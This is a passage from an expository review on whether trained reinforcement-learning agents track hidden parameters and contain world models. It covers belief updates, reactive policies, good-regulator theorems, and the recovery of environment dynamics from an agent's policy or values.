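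| Memory from a different episode | The probe learned what episodes usually look like | Wijmans and colleagues |
| Prediction from behaviour alone | The agent's movements already give the future away | Kutscher and colleagues |
| Made-up labels (a "control task") | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything | Allchin |

In Allchin's simplest task, the agent watches a string of 0s and 1s. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent earns a reward if the string ends with an even number of 1s. The hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The best strategy is to track this and, if the agent controls the last symbol, pick the one that makes the count even. This wins every time the agent controls the last step and half the time otherwise, or 75% overall. Random play wins 50%, or 0.67 of the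 best possible score.

A recurrent network can represent the odd/even state perfectly when trained directly to report it, but reward alone often failed to teach it the state. With a weak training algorithm, agents scored 0.66 of the best possible, no better than random, and a linear probe for the state beat the most-common-answer baseline by only 1 percentage point. With a stronger algorithm, agents scored about 0.8 and the probe's margin was 13 to 20 points, compared with roughly 46 points under direct training. Training in an environment with a hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent tracks that state, even when its network can.

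The odd/even task belongs to a class in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state (a 1 swaps odd and even, and a 0 leaves them alone). Of 103 such tasks that Allchin set aside for testing, agents failed the state probe on 86, and on most of those they also earned weak reward. Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state. Allchin calls it a "perception gap" when the network could hold the state but the trained policy doesn't.

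In the opposite failure, which Allchin calls a "planning gap", the state is decodable but the reward stays low. In the odd/even task, an agent with this gap would reliably hold "odd" in memory but still pick the wrong final symbol. From the reward alone, you could not tell it apart from an agent that had lost count. The variant of PrivilegedDreamer that learned to decode friction but never passed the value to its controller may be another example.

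The name "planning gap" could mislead, because an agent can play the odd/even task perfectly without lookahead. It needs only a tiny lookup table that, on the last step, gives 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent with a planning gap may have failed to connect the state it holds to the action it takes. To test that connection, Allchin edits the network's activity along the direction that the probe uses to read the state and checks whether the chosen action changes as the task's rules predict. The control is an edit of the same size in a random direction.

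## Theory of what tracking a hidden parameter requires

Control theorists showed long ago that an agent can estimate a hidden parameter, and act well on the estimate, without lookahead at run time. Exact estimation uses a model of the dynamics, but only in a limited way, and a good estimator can sometimes work without one.

### Updating a belief

Suppose an agent holds the belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, get the new belief from Bayes' rule:

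$$b'(s') = \Pr(s' \mid o, a, b) = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a, b)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

If the observation depends only on the state the agent has reached, the first factor on top is $O(o \mid s')$. The agent could have come to $s'$ from any of the old states, so the second factor is a sum over all of them, each weighted by its old probability. The denominator only rescales the result, which leaves the rule that Lambrechts and colleagues used to calculate exact beliefs in their mazes:

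$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The command "east" moves the robot one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west otherwise, and the robot stays put if a wall is in the way. It is equally likely to start on any of the three identical squares. After one "east" command, the probabilities are 0.067 for square 1, 0.300 for square 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for square 4. The robot doesn't see the goal, so the goal's probability drops to zero, and rescaling the others gives 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After a second "east" command without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.736.

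This calculation uses only the effects of moving east, which is what the robot did, and not the effects of moving west.

A hidden parameter such as friction fits the same rule if the state includes it. Friction doesn't change during the episode, so the only sum left is over the ordinary states:

$$b'(s', \mu) \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T_\mu(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s, \mu).$$

If the sensors show the ordinary state exactly, this shrinks to

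$$b'(\mu) \propto T_\mu(s' \mid s, a)\, b(\mu).$$

Each candidate friction value gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the latest observation. When the robot tapped its brakes, the odds moved to about five to one in favour of wax. If a second tap gives the same reading and the sensor's errors are independent, the odds multiply to about 25 to one. If the robot rolls at a steady speed, every friction value predicts the same motion, so the belief doesn't change.

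Choosing by lookahead takes much more. An agent that looks one step ahead from belief $b$ has to calculate

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, V(b_a^o)$$

for every available action $a$ and pick the highest. Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, $b_a^o$ the belief the agent would hold after taking $a$ and seeing $o$, and $V$ the value of holding it. The calculation covers actions the agent won't take and observations that may never arrive. The belief update has no reward in it, and no maximum over actions.

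An agent that runs the exact update contains a predictive model. Its $T(s' \mid s, a)$ must work for whichever action comes next, so an engineer could feed it hypothetical actions and read off its predictions.

### Estimating friction without predicting anything

Nothing forces a trained network to estimate friction this way. Take $g$ as 10 m/s². Locked wheels slow the robot at a rate of $\mu g$, so if the speedometer shows a deceleration of 2 m/s², the friction is $2/10 = 0.2$. The whole estimator is one division:

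$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{drop in speed}}{g\,\Delta t}.$$

A tap lasting a tenth of a second, with a sensor error of 0.15 m/s, gives the friction to within about 0.15. Averaging nine taps reduces the error to about 0.05. If all friction values are equally likely at the start and the errors follow a bell curve, this average is the peak of the exact Bayesian belief, so the robot loses no accuracy by skipping the forward model.

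The division is a model in the sense that it encodes the law that deceleration equals $\mu g$, but it encodes that law for only one action and infers the cause from the effect. It can't be used to predict where the robot would end up if it steered, coasted or braked at half strength. A recurrent network can learn a similar calculation by regression from sensor readings to friction, which is roughly how Ren and colleagues trained the payload estimator in LOAD. Both methods put the same friction value in memory, so a probe that finds an accurate value there can't distinguish them.

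### Why an optimal policy can be a function of the belief

An agent with an accurate belief still has to choose an action. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) described the general framework for controlling a process whose state the controller can't fully observe. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought these ideas from operations research into artificial intelligence.

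The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history. If two histories lead to the same belief, any way of choosing actions from then on has the same chance of producing each observation and each reward after either history. The same choices are therefore best in both cases, and the agent can forget which history it had. Equivalently, Lambrechts and colleagues state that the value of an action depends on the history only through the belief.

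This lets Kaelbling and colleagues treat the belief as the state of a new problem, in which the agent always sees the state. When rewards are discounted and there is no deadline, such a problem always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Here the state is the belief, so there is an optimal policy $\pi^*(b)$ that maps beliefs to actions. (With a deadline, it also depends on how many steps are left.) Finding this policy usually takes a lot of lookahead, working backwards through every action and observation, but an engineer can do that once, on another computer, before the agent acts.

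Their best example is the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door gives $+10$, and opening the tiger's door gives $-100$. The agent can also listen for a growl, which gives $-1$ and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. After two growls on the left, the probability that the tiger is there is about 97%, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about $+6.7$. The optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door.

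The agent can follow this rule just by counting. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting machine a plan graph. It has a few nodes, each labelled with an action, and arrows that give the next node after each observation. The agent only keeps track of its current node, and it acts optimally without storing any probabilities or a model of the tiger.

An agent can give up immediate reward for information it will use later without thinking ahead, though an onlooker might well say it is. The optimal function from beliefs to actions already includes information-gathering. For example, a reactive robot can tap its brakes on entering a new hall because that is the best action when its belief is undecided.

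The plan graph can become large. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent had to hear five more growls from one side than the other before acting, and the graph grew accordingly. They note that there is no known limit on the size of the optimal graph in terms of the size of the problem. In a complicated environment, a network may not have room to store every answer, and calculating some of them when needed could be more efficient. This is a decent reason to suspect that training might sometimes produce lookahead, but it doesn't show that it has done so in any particular network.

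### Networks that match Bayes-optimal agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks learn machines like the tiger counter. They used 14 tasks simple enough to solve exactly. At the start of each 20-step episode, the simulator drew a hidden parameter, such as a coin's bias, and kept it fixed. In ten tasks, the network predicted the next observation. The other four were bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible.

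Mikulik and colleagues compared their trained networks, which were LSTMs, with Bayes-optimal agents, which do as well on average as any agent can, given how the simulator draws the parameter. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents, and networks trained from different random starting points converged to the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared how the two agents work internally. Each agent is a state machine, with an internal state that changes with every input and determines the output. One machine simulates another if you can translate every state of the second into a state of the first so that the translated states follow the same transitions and give the same outputs. The researchers trained small networks to translate states in both directions and measured the mismatch.

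Translating the LSTM's states into the optimal agent's worked very well. Translating in the other direction worked less well, plausibly because the LSTM keeps information that the optimal agent discards. An optimal predictor of coin flips needs only the number of heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. The LSTM may be in different states after these two sequences, since training doesn't reward discarding the order. One optimal state would then correspond to several LSTM states, and the optimal state alone couldn't determine which one the LSTM is in.

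In the bandit tasks, the internal states of untrained LSTMs, tested as a control, often matched the optimal agent's states about as closely as those of trained LSTMs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives nearly every history a distinct state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The match between states is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the argument has to rest mostly on the outputs.

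The optimal agent in the bandit tasks keeps a record of wins and losses for each machine and looks up a score, called a Gittins index, which takes into account the value of learning more about that machine. It then plays the machine with the higher score. Because Mikulik and colleagues calculated the scores in advance, their optimal agent only updates a few statistics and compares two stored numbers at run time, yet it explores sensibly and balances present and future reward. A network equivalent to this agent tracks the hidden parameter but has a reactive policy.

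It is less clear how far this generalizes. Mikulik and colleagues expect training to push agents towards Bayes-optimal behaviour and to reach it where possible, but only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. In ten of their 14 tasks, they also trained the network directly on its prediction errors, which are a much stronger signal about the hidden parameter than reward is. Allchin's agents, trained on reward alone, often failed to track something as simple as odd and even. The coin and slot-machine experiments also can't show whether a network models the consequences of its actions, because those tasks have essentially no dynamics. Pulling a lever, for example, doesn't change what the machine will pay next time.

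### A planner and a fixed rule that always agree

For a case with real dynamics, go back to a robot that has to stay on a mark. Say it is $s$ metres off the mark, moves $a$ metres each second, and gets small random shoves $w$:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w_t.$$

The penalty each second is $s^2 + a^2$, so being off the mark counts equally with moving. This is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. Zhu gives the general version, in which the optimal action is always a fixed multiple of the state, found by working backwards in time with a formula called the Riccati recursion.

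The recursion is short here. Suppose the total cost from the next second onwards is $P$ times the square of the robot's offset. The best move now minimizes $a^2 + P(s + a)^2$, which gives

$$a = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,s, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}.$$

The shoves add a constant to the cost, so they don't affect the choice. If you repeat the step, $P$ settles at 1.618 and the rule becomes $a = -0.618\,s$, so the robot should always move about 62% of the way back to the mark.

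A second robot could use model predictive control, as PlaNet did, and replan every second. Each plan covers the next $N$ seconds and includes a penalty of $1.618\,s^2$ on the state where it would end. The recursion maps $P = 1.618$ to itself, so the first planned move is $-0.618\,s$ for any $N$. The second robot therefore always makes the same move as the first, even though it plans ahead and the first only multiplies $s$ by a constant.

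The agreement depends on the planner's terminal cost. A planner that ignores everything after its horizon moves 50% of the way back when it plans two steps, 60% when it plans three and 61.5% when it plans four. The agreement also requires unconstrained moves, because if a wall or a weak motor limits them, the best action is generally no longer a fixed multiple of the offset.

Suppose the robot now has a noisy position sensor, with errors as large as the random shoves. The best estimate of its position comes from a Kalman filter, which is the belief update worked out for linear motion and bell-curve noise. Once the filter settles, it predicts the new position from the old estimate and the move just made, then shifts the prediction 61.8% of the way towards the sensor reading $o_t$:

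$$\hat s_t = 0.382\,(\hat s_{t-1} + a_{t-1}) + 0.618\, o_t.$$

The optimal controller applies the same multiple as before to this estimate, a result that control theorists call the separation principle. But the move just made was itself $-0.618\,\hat s_{t-1}$, so the bracket equals $0.382\,\hat s_{t-1}$, and the whole controller becomes

$$\hat s_t = 0.146\,\hat s_{t-1} + 0.618\,o_t, \qquad a_t = -0.618\,\hat s_t.$$

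This controller stores one number and performs three multiplications. The constant 0.146 incorporates the prediction step, and no part of the controller predicts or compares anything. Still, a probe would read the robot's best estimate of its position perfectly from memory, and no controller could do better on this task.

An outsider couldn't recover the dynamics from this controller either. Its input-output behavior is $a_t = 0.146\,a_{t-1} - 0.382\,o_t$, which has two coefficients, but the environment has at least four unknowns: how the offset changes on its own, how strongly the motor acts, the ratio of the two costs, and the ratio of the two kinds of noise. Many different environments therefore lead to the same controller.

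In linear quadratic control, the optimal controller acts as if its estimate were exact, a property called certainty equivalence. This property usually fails when a parameter is hidden. If the robot didn't know how strongly its motor acted, the unknown would multiply the action and the problem would no longer be linear. A small test move might then be worth making, and the optimal policy would depend on how uncertain the estimate is. The general argument from the tiger problem still holds, so the optimal policy is still a function of the belief.

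### The sliding robot

The braking robot example shows where a stored rule and a simulation differ. Two robots have the same friction estimator, with $g$ fixed at 10 m/s² and the speed at 2 m/s. The first stores the formula $v^2/(2\mu g)$ and locks its wheels when the distance to the mark equals the result.

The second simulates the slide from each possible braking point and picks the best point. It divides time into short steps, lowers the speed by $\mu g\,\Delta t$ in each step and adds up the distances. On wax ($\mu = 0.2$) with steps of a quarter of a second, it gets 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06 metres, or 1.0 in total.

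On a uniform floor, the two robots brake at the same point. On wax they brake 1.0 metre before the mark, and on rubber with $\mu = 0.5$ they brake 0.4 metres before it. If an experimenter changes the friction estimate in each robot's memory from 0.2 to 0.5 on the waxed floor, both brake 0.4 metres before the mark and slide 0.6 metres past it. This proves that the estimate drives the braking, but it doesn't distinguish the robots because both respond in the same way.

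Now suppose the last 0.2 metres before the mark are rubber and the rest of the floor is wax, and that both robots can see the seam and have an accurate friction value for each surface. A robot that brakes 0.7 metres out slides 0.5 metres on wax, which cuts $v^2$ from 4 to 2, and then needs $2/(2 \times 0.5 \times 10) = 0.2$ metres on the rubber, so it stops on the mark. The simulating robot finds this braking point without new training, because it looks up the friction under the wheels in every slice. The stored formula takes only one friction value, and none of the obvious choices works.

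| Situation | Stored formula brakes at | Simulation brakes at | Formula robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax throughout | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | On the mark |
| Rubber throughout | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | On the mark |
| Wax, estimate edited to 0.5 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m past it |
| Wax then rubber, formula uses 0.2 | 1.0 m | 0.7 m | 0.12 m short |
| Wax then rubber, formula uses 0.5 | 0.4 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m past it |

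It would be a mistake to conclude that only a simulating robot can handle a mixed floor. If training had included floors like this one, a network could have learned a longer formula,

$$d = r + \frac{v^2 - 2\mu_2 g r}{2\mu_1 g},$$

where $r$ is the length of the rubber strip, $\mu_2$ its friction and $\mu_1$ the friction of the wax. With $r = 0.2$ this gives 0.7 metres. A floor with three strips would defeat the longer formula in turn. If training included floors with any number of strips, the most compact thing for a network to learn might well be a loop that works through them one at a time, and that would be a simulation. So a success on a mixed floor means little until you know which floors the robot trained on.

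The example also depends on locked wheels, which commit the robot to a slide. A robot that can adjust its brakes could start braking early, detect the extra grip when it crosses the seam, and ease off slightly. Feedback would then replace much of the simulation needed here, and a reactive policy could succeed.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

According to an old and popular argument, anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, so the account above must be wrong somewhere. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and added that the living brain must therefore form models of its environment.

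In their set-up, the system produces an event $s$, the regulator responds with an event $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. For the sliding robot, $s$ could be the floor, $r$ the braking point and $z$ the place where it stops. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which means making them as predictable as possible.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another on the same floor. If it moved some probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one, the outcomes would become more predictable, so it wasn't optimal. On any given floor, then, every response it uses leads to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. The regulator is then a function $r = h(s)$, with exactly one response to each event.

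In the theorem, "model" means only this function. Conant and Ashby explain that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". For the robot, $h$ maps the friction to a braking point, so the stored formula fully satisfies the theorem. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal controller is a deterministic function of the situation, and a reactive policy is such a function.

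The function can even be a constant. The robot that rolls into a padded rail on every floor always ends up in the same place, so its outcomes have zero entropy and it counts as an optimal regulator. So does a robot that always hits the same wall, because entropy measures how much the outcomes vary, not how desirable they are. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex.

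Li and colleagues like the spirit of the paper but think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) is more enthusiastic, and says Conant and Ashby found that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system. The proof doesn't establish this, because nothing in it describes what the system would have done under a different response.

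Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a better theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They agree that Conant and Ashby didn't prove what their title claims, and they use a different notion of a model. An observer picks a set of good states, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. They prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, in a way that stays consistent as sensor readings come in. Each belief is a set of possibilities, without probabilities.

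The theorem needs very few assumptions, but its conclusion is fairly weak. Virgo and colleagues say that the model may be trivial, which is how they account for simple machines that do their job with no apparent model. For example, if an agent has a single internal state and happens to stay safe, the observer can assign it the unchanging belief "the world is somewhere in the safe region". They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could assign different ones. The assigned beliefs are about the present state of the environment, so the theorem is closest to the tracking claim.

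The other classic result is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Virgo and colleagues note that its assumptions are strong, and it concerns a more specific kind of model. Suppose a slope pushes the robot 0.1 metres off its mark every second, and the robot corrects by moving half of its current offset $s$. It settles 0.2 metres away, where the correction cancels the push. Now suppose the robot also has a memory $z$ that adds up all its past offsets, and it moves by $-0.5s - 0.1z$. The memory stops changing only when the offset is zero, so the robot can settle only on the mark, where $z = 1$. If the push doubles, $z$ settles at 2 and the robot still ends up on the mark.

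Roughly, Francis and Wonham showed that a controller which cancels a whole family of disturbances, and keeps doing so when the system's own properties change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates them. A constant push stays the same over time, and the running total $z$ copies this by holding its value when there is no error. A probe on $z$ would decode the slope precisely. So the principle gives a reason to expect hidden constants, such as friction, to show up in the memory of a good controller. But the principle requires only a model of the disturbance, not a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to every action it could take. The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns that second kind of model, but it assumes much more than good regulation.

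## Theorems and algorithms that recover a model of the world from a policy or its values

Richens and colleagues start from an agent that can pursue many different goals, a much bigger demand than keeping one quantity steady. They prove that someone who gives such an agent goals and observes only its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

### Offering an agent two bets

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It is also "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that maps the history and a goal to an action.

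A goal is a list of steps to complete in order, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, and completing any one of them counts as success. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or go and find an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible policy, for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$:

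$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often the braking robot ends up on its mark when it locks its wheels at a certain speed and place. Patches of dust make the slide unpredictable, and the true probability of hitting the mark is 0.3. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of flashing one of its two lights and then attempting the slide ten times. If it flashes the left light, it succeeds by hitting the mark at most $k$ times. If it flashes the right light, it succeeds by hitting the mark more than $k$ times.

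The robot can't influence how any single slide turns out, and it can always drive back for another attempt because the environment is communicating. So the only decision that matters is which light to flash.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ hits | Chance of more than $k$ hits | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

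A perfect agent switches lights at $k = 3$, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 0.3. The switch always comes at the median number of hits, which is never more than one away from the average. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. With $\delta = 0.4$, it could flash the left light at $k = 2$, since 38% is just over 60% of 62%, and the estimate would then be 0.2.

More attempts give a finer estimate. A goal with $N$ attempts has depth $n = 2N + 1$, one step for the light and two for each attempt. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

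$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 201$, or 100 attempts, the bound is 0.05. This is pessimistic for a perfect agent, whose switching point determines the probability to within about 0.01. The bound is more interesting for bad agents. With $\delta = 0.9$, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but if it maintains at least that rate for goals of depth 2,001, the bound is again 0.05.

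The bound is much less useful for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the bound for the same perfect agent with $n = 201$ is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so the recovered model could leave the event out. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never need to learn such transitions. This is a problem for a supervisor who wants to use the model to check plans for a small chance of disaster.

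### Short-sighted agents, and a test on small environments

The bound gives no information at depth 1, because its denominator is zero. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which are competent only at goals they must reach immediately after their first action. They prove that no procedure can use such an agent's policy to put a useful limit on a transition probability.

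The proof uses a world where the next state has the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal for every immediate goal. Any policy an outsider observes could therefore have come from such a world, and any given transition probability in that world could be anything from 0 to 1.

A myopic policy still gives some information. If the agent picks action $a$ over action $b$ when asked to reach a state immediately, then $a$ is at least as likely as $b$ to get there. This ranks the actions without revealing their probabilities, since an immediate goal requires only a ranking. Longer goals reveal the probabilities because they make the agent compare a count of successes against a threshold.

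Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the average error still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the bound suggests.

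However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random steps and calculated its choices from those estimates. Ten thousand steps give an agent about 100 tries at each combination of state and action, and estimating a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries leaves a typical error of about 0.03. The error in the recovered probabilities levels off at nearly the same value, 0.031, however deep the goals.

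The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes, from the agent's choices alone. This is a success, but these agents were already known to have a model, and the dispute is about agents that may not have one.

### Random policies, hidden states and average performance

Many real policies choose actions at random, and many real environments hide part of their state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

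For random policies, the failure rate $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which light to flash succeeds half the time, because exactly one of the two bets wins. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent passes with $\delta = 0.5$ even though its choices reveal nothing about the world. When $\delta$ is below one half, the agent must choose the better bet more than half the time whenever one bet is clearly better. The guarantee is still weaker than for a deterministic agent, with a bound of about 0.12 instead of 0.065 for $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.4$ and 100 attempts.

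Cifuentes also uses much simpler goals. The ten-attempt goal above expands to a list of 1,024 alternatives, one for each order of hits and misses. Cifuentes needs only two, hitting the mark $r$ times in a row or missing it $s$ times in a row. At $P = 0.3$, one hit (30%) is less likely than three straight misses (34%) but more likely than four (24%). An agent that chooses correctly in both cases reveals that $P$ lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

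The theorem also extends to hidden states, and it holds even when the agent can't see anything. After flashing the right light, the blind agent can move at random. The goal has no deadline, so random movement will eventually bring the agent to the right state and the right action ten times, and the hits will come at the usual rate. The agent might complete the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes concedes that this is counterintuitive, and suspects that the theorem might fail if agents also had to be quick.

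The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only the agent's observations and all states look alike, the best policy is the same whatever the dynamics are, so nobody can recover the dynamics from it.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers goals about observations. It proves "selection theorems", which show that an agent must have certain internal structure to perform well on a set of tasks. The theorems assume only that the agent does well on average over the tasks, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that it does well on every goal.

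When the agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities can still be recovered if average regret (the average shortfall from the best possible success rate) is low. The guarantee is loose, since an average shortfall of 5% over goals with 100 attempts allows an average error of up to roughly 0.24 in the recovered probabilities.

When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. The robot might have to bet on whether the camera will show the mark directly underneath if the wheels lock now. A robot with low regret must usually answer correctly when the odds clearly favor one answer. But its answers don't reveal the odds, since it should say yes at both 60% and 90%. The experimenter can recover them by offering the robot a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret,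 the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

The same paper has a theorem about memory that applies to hidden friction. Suppose the robot has tapped its brakes on either wax or rubber, and the camera now shows the same view on both. Locking the wheels would leave it on the mark 90% of the time on wax and 10% of the time on rubber. If its memory holds no information from the tap, the robot has to make the same bet on both floors, and its average score over the two falls at least 44% short of the best possible. A robot with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two floors.

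This strengthens the case for tracking. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that a belief is sufficient for acting well, and the memory theorem shows that something like a belief is necessary, at least for the distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee an agent will distinguish situations that its goals never require it to distinguish.

### Working backwards from values

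Many model-free agents learn values instead of learning a policy directly. The value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues goal $g$. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* when such values determine the environment's dynamics.

An agent's values for a single goal often aren't enough to recover a model of its world. Take a maze with a reward at the exit and a discount factor of 0.9, so that arriving in a room $d$ steps from the exit is worth $0.9^d$. Rooms A and B are both two steps away, so arriving in either is worth 0.81. The agent stands in room C, and its value for taking the left door is 0.81. That value would be the same whether the door led to A or to B. Researchers use the term value equivalence for cases like this, where different worlds give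 an agent exactly the same values.

If we add a second goal, one step from A and three steps from B, arriving in A is worth 0.9 for that goal and arriving in B is worth 0.729. If the agent's value for the left door is 0.9 for that goal, the door leads to A. A room can be identified by its worths for the various goals, and the more goals there are, the less likely two rooms are to have the same set of worths.

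Doors that lead to random places are harder. Say the left door can lead to rooms worth 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the exit. A door that always leads to the middle room has a value of 0.81. So does a door that leads to the best room 47% of the time and the worst room 53% of the time. In general, each goal supplies one equation,

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,M(s',g), \qquad M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g),$$

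where $M(s',g)$ is what arriving in $s'$ is worth: the reward there plus the discounted value $V$ of continuing. The unknowns are the probabilities, one for each possible next state.

Letcher and colleagues prove that as many suitable goals as there are states uniquely determine the transition probabilities. If each action has at most $N$ possible outcomes, $N - 1$ goals are enough when you know which outcomes are possible, and $2N - 1$ when you don't. In a world without randomness, one goal is nearly always enough if the reward differs from state to state, because then almost no two states have the same value. One goal is not enough in the maze because only the exit has a reward. Extra policies or discount factors cannot replace extra goals, because for every number of states from four up, there are environments whose dynamics cannot be determined from any single goal, even with the values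 of every policy at every discount factor.

To find the dynamics in practice, they use an algorithm called P-learning. Ordinary Q-learning takes the world as given and adjusts the values until each one agrees with the reward and value that follow it. P-learning takes the values as given and adjusts a model of the world until they agree:

1. Start with a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action, with arbitrary parameters.
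2. Pick a state, an action and a goal, and use the model to predict the next state.
3. Add the reward in that state to the discounted value of continuing from it, and subtract the agent's value for the original action.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the square of this difference smaller, then repeat with other states, actions and goals.

The procedure needs the agent's values, its policy and the reward functions, but no recordings of the real environment. In a finite environment, Letcher and colleagues show that the model settles at the starting guess $P_0$ plus a correction:

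$$P_\infty(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + M^{+}\big(Q(s,a) - M\,P_0(s,a)\big).$$

The bracket is the gap between the agent's values and the values that the starting guess implies, where $M$ is now the whole table of worths. Multiplying the gap by the pseudo-inverse $M^+$ (the nearest thing to an inverse when none exists) gives the smallest change to the guess that closes the gap as far as possible. Any part of the model that the values don't determine stays as it was in the guess, but with enough suitable goals the values determine the whole model.

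Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm whose fingertip has to touch a target. They trained agents on four targets, one unit from the centre in each direction, and gave a reward only when the fingertip was within 0.2 of the target. Their theory for continuous states and rewards of this kind needs infinitely many goals, so four shouldn't have been enough. The agents' values were also poor, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

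They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals the agents had never had. The goals were a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The new policies came close to optimal on all three.

Such bad values can probably yield such a good model because P-learning uses only single steps, and training pushes each value to be consistent with the next one along a real transition. Small inconsistencies add up over a long path, so the values can end up far from the truth while each step remains nearly consistent with the real dynamics.

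The figure of 0.00012 is hard to judge by itself because the arm moves very little in one time step, so a model that predicted no movement might also score well, depending on how the error is normalized. Molinari and colleagues had the same problem with camera images and predicted the change instead. The new policies are much better evidence, because nobody could train an arm to reach a target speed in a model where nothing moves.

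In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the models' shared mistakes might also come from something else they have in common, such as the extraction procedure.

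### A value function that reflects the rules of Crafter

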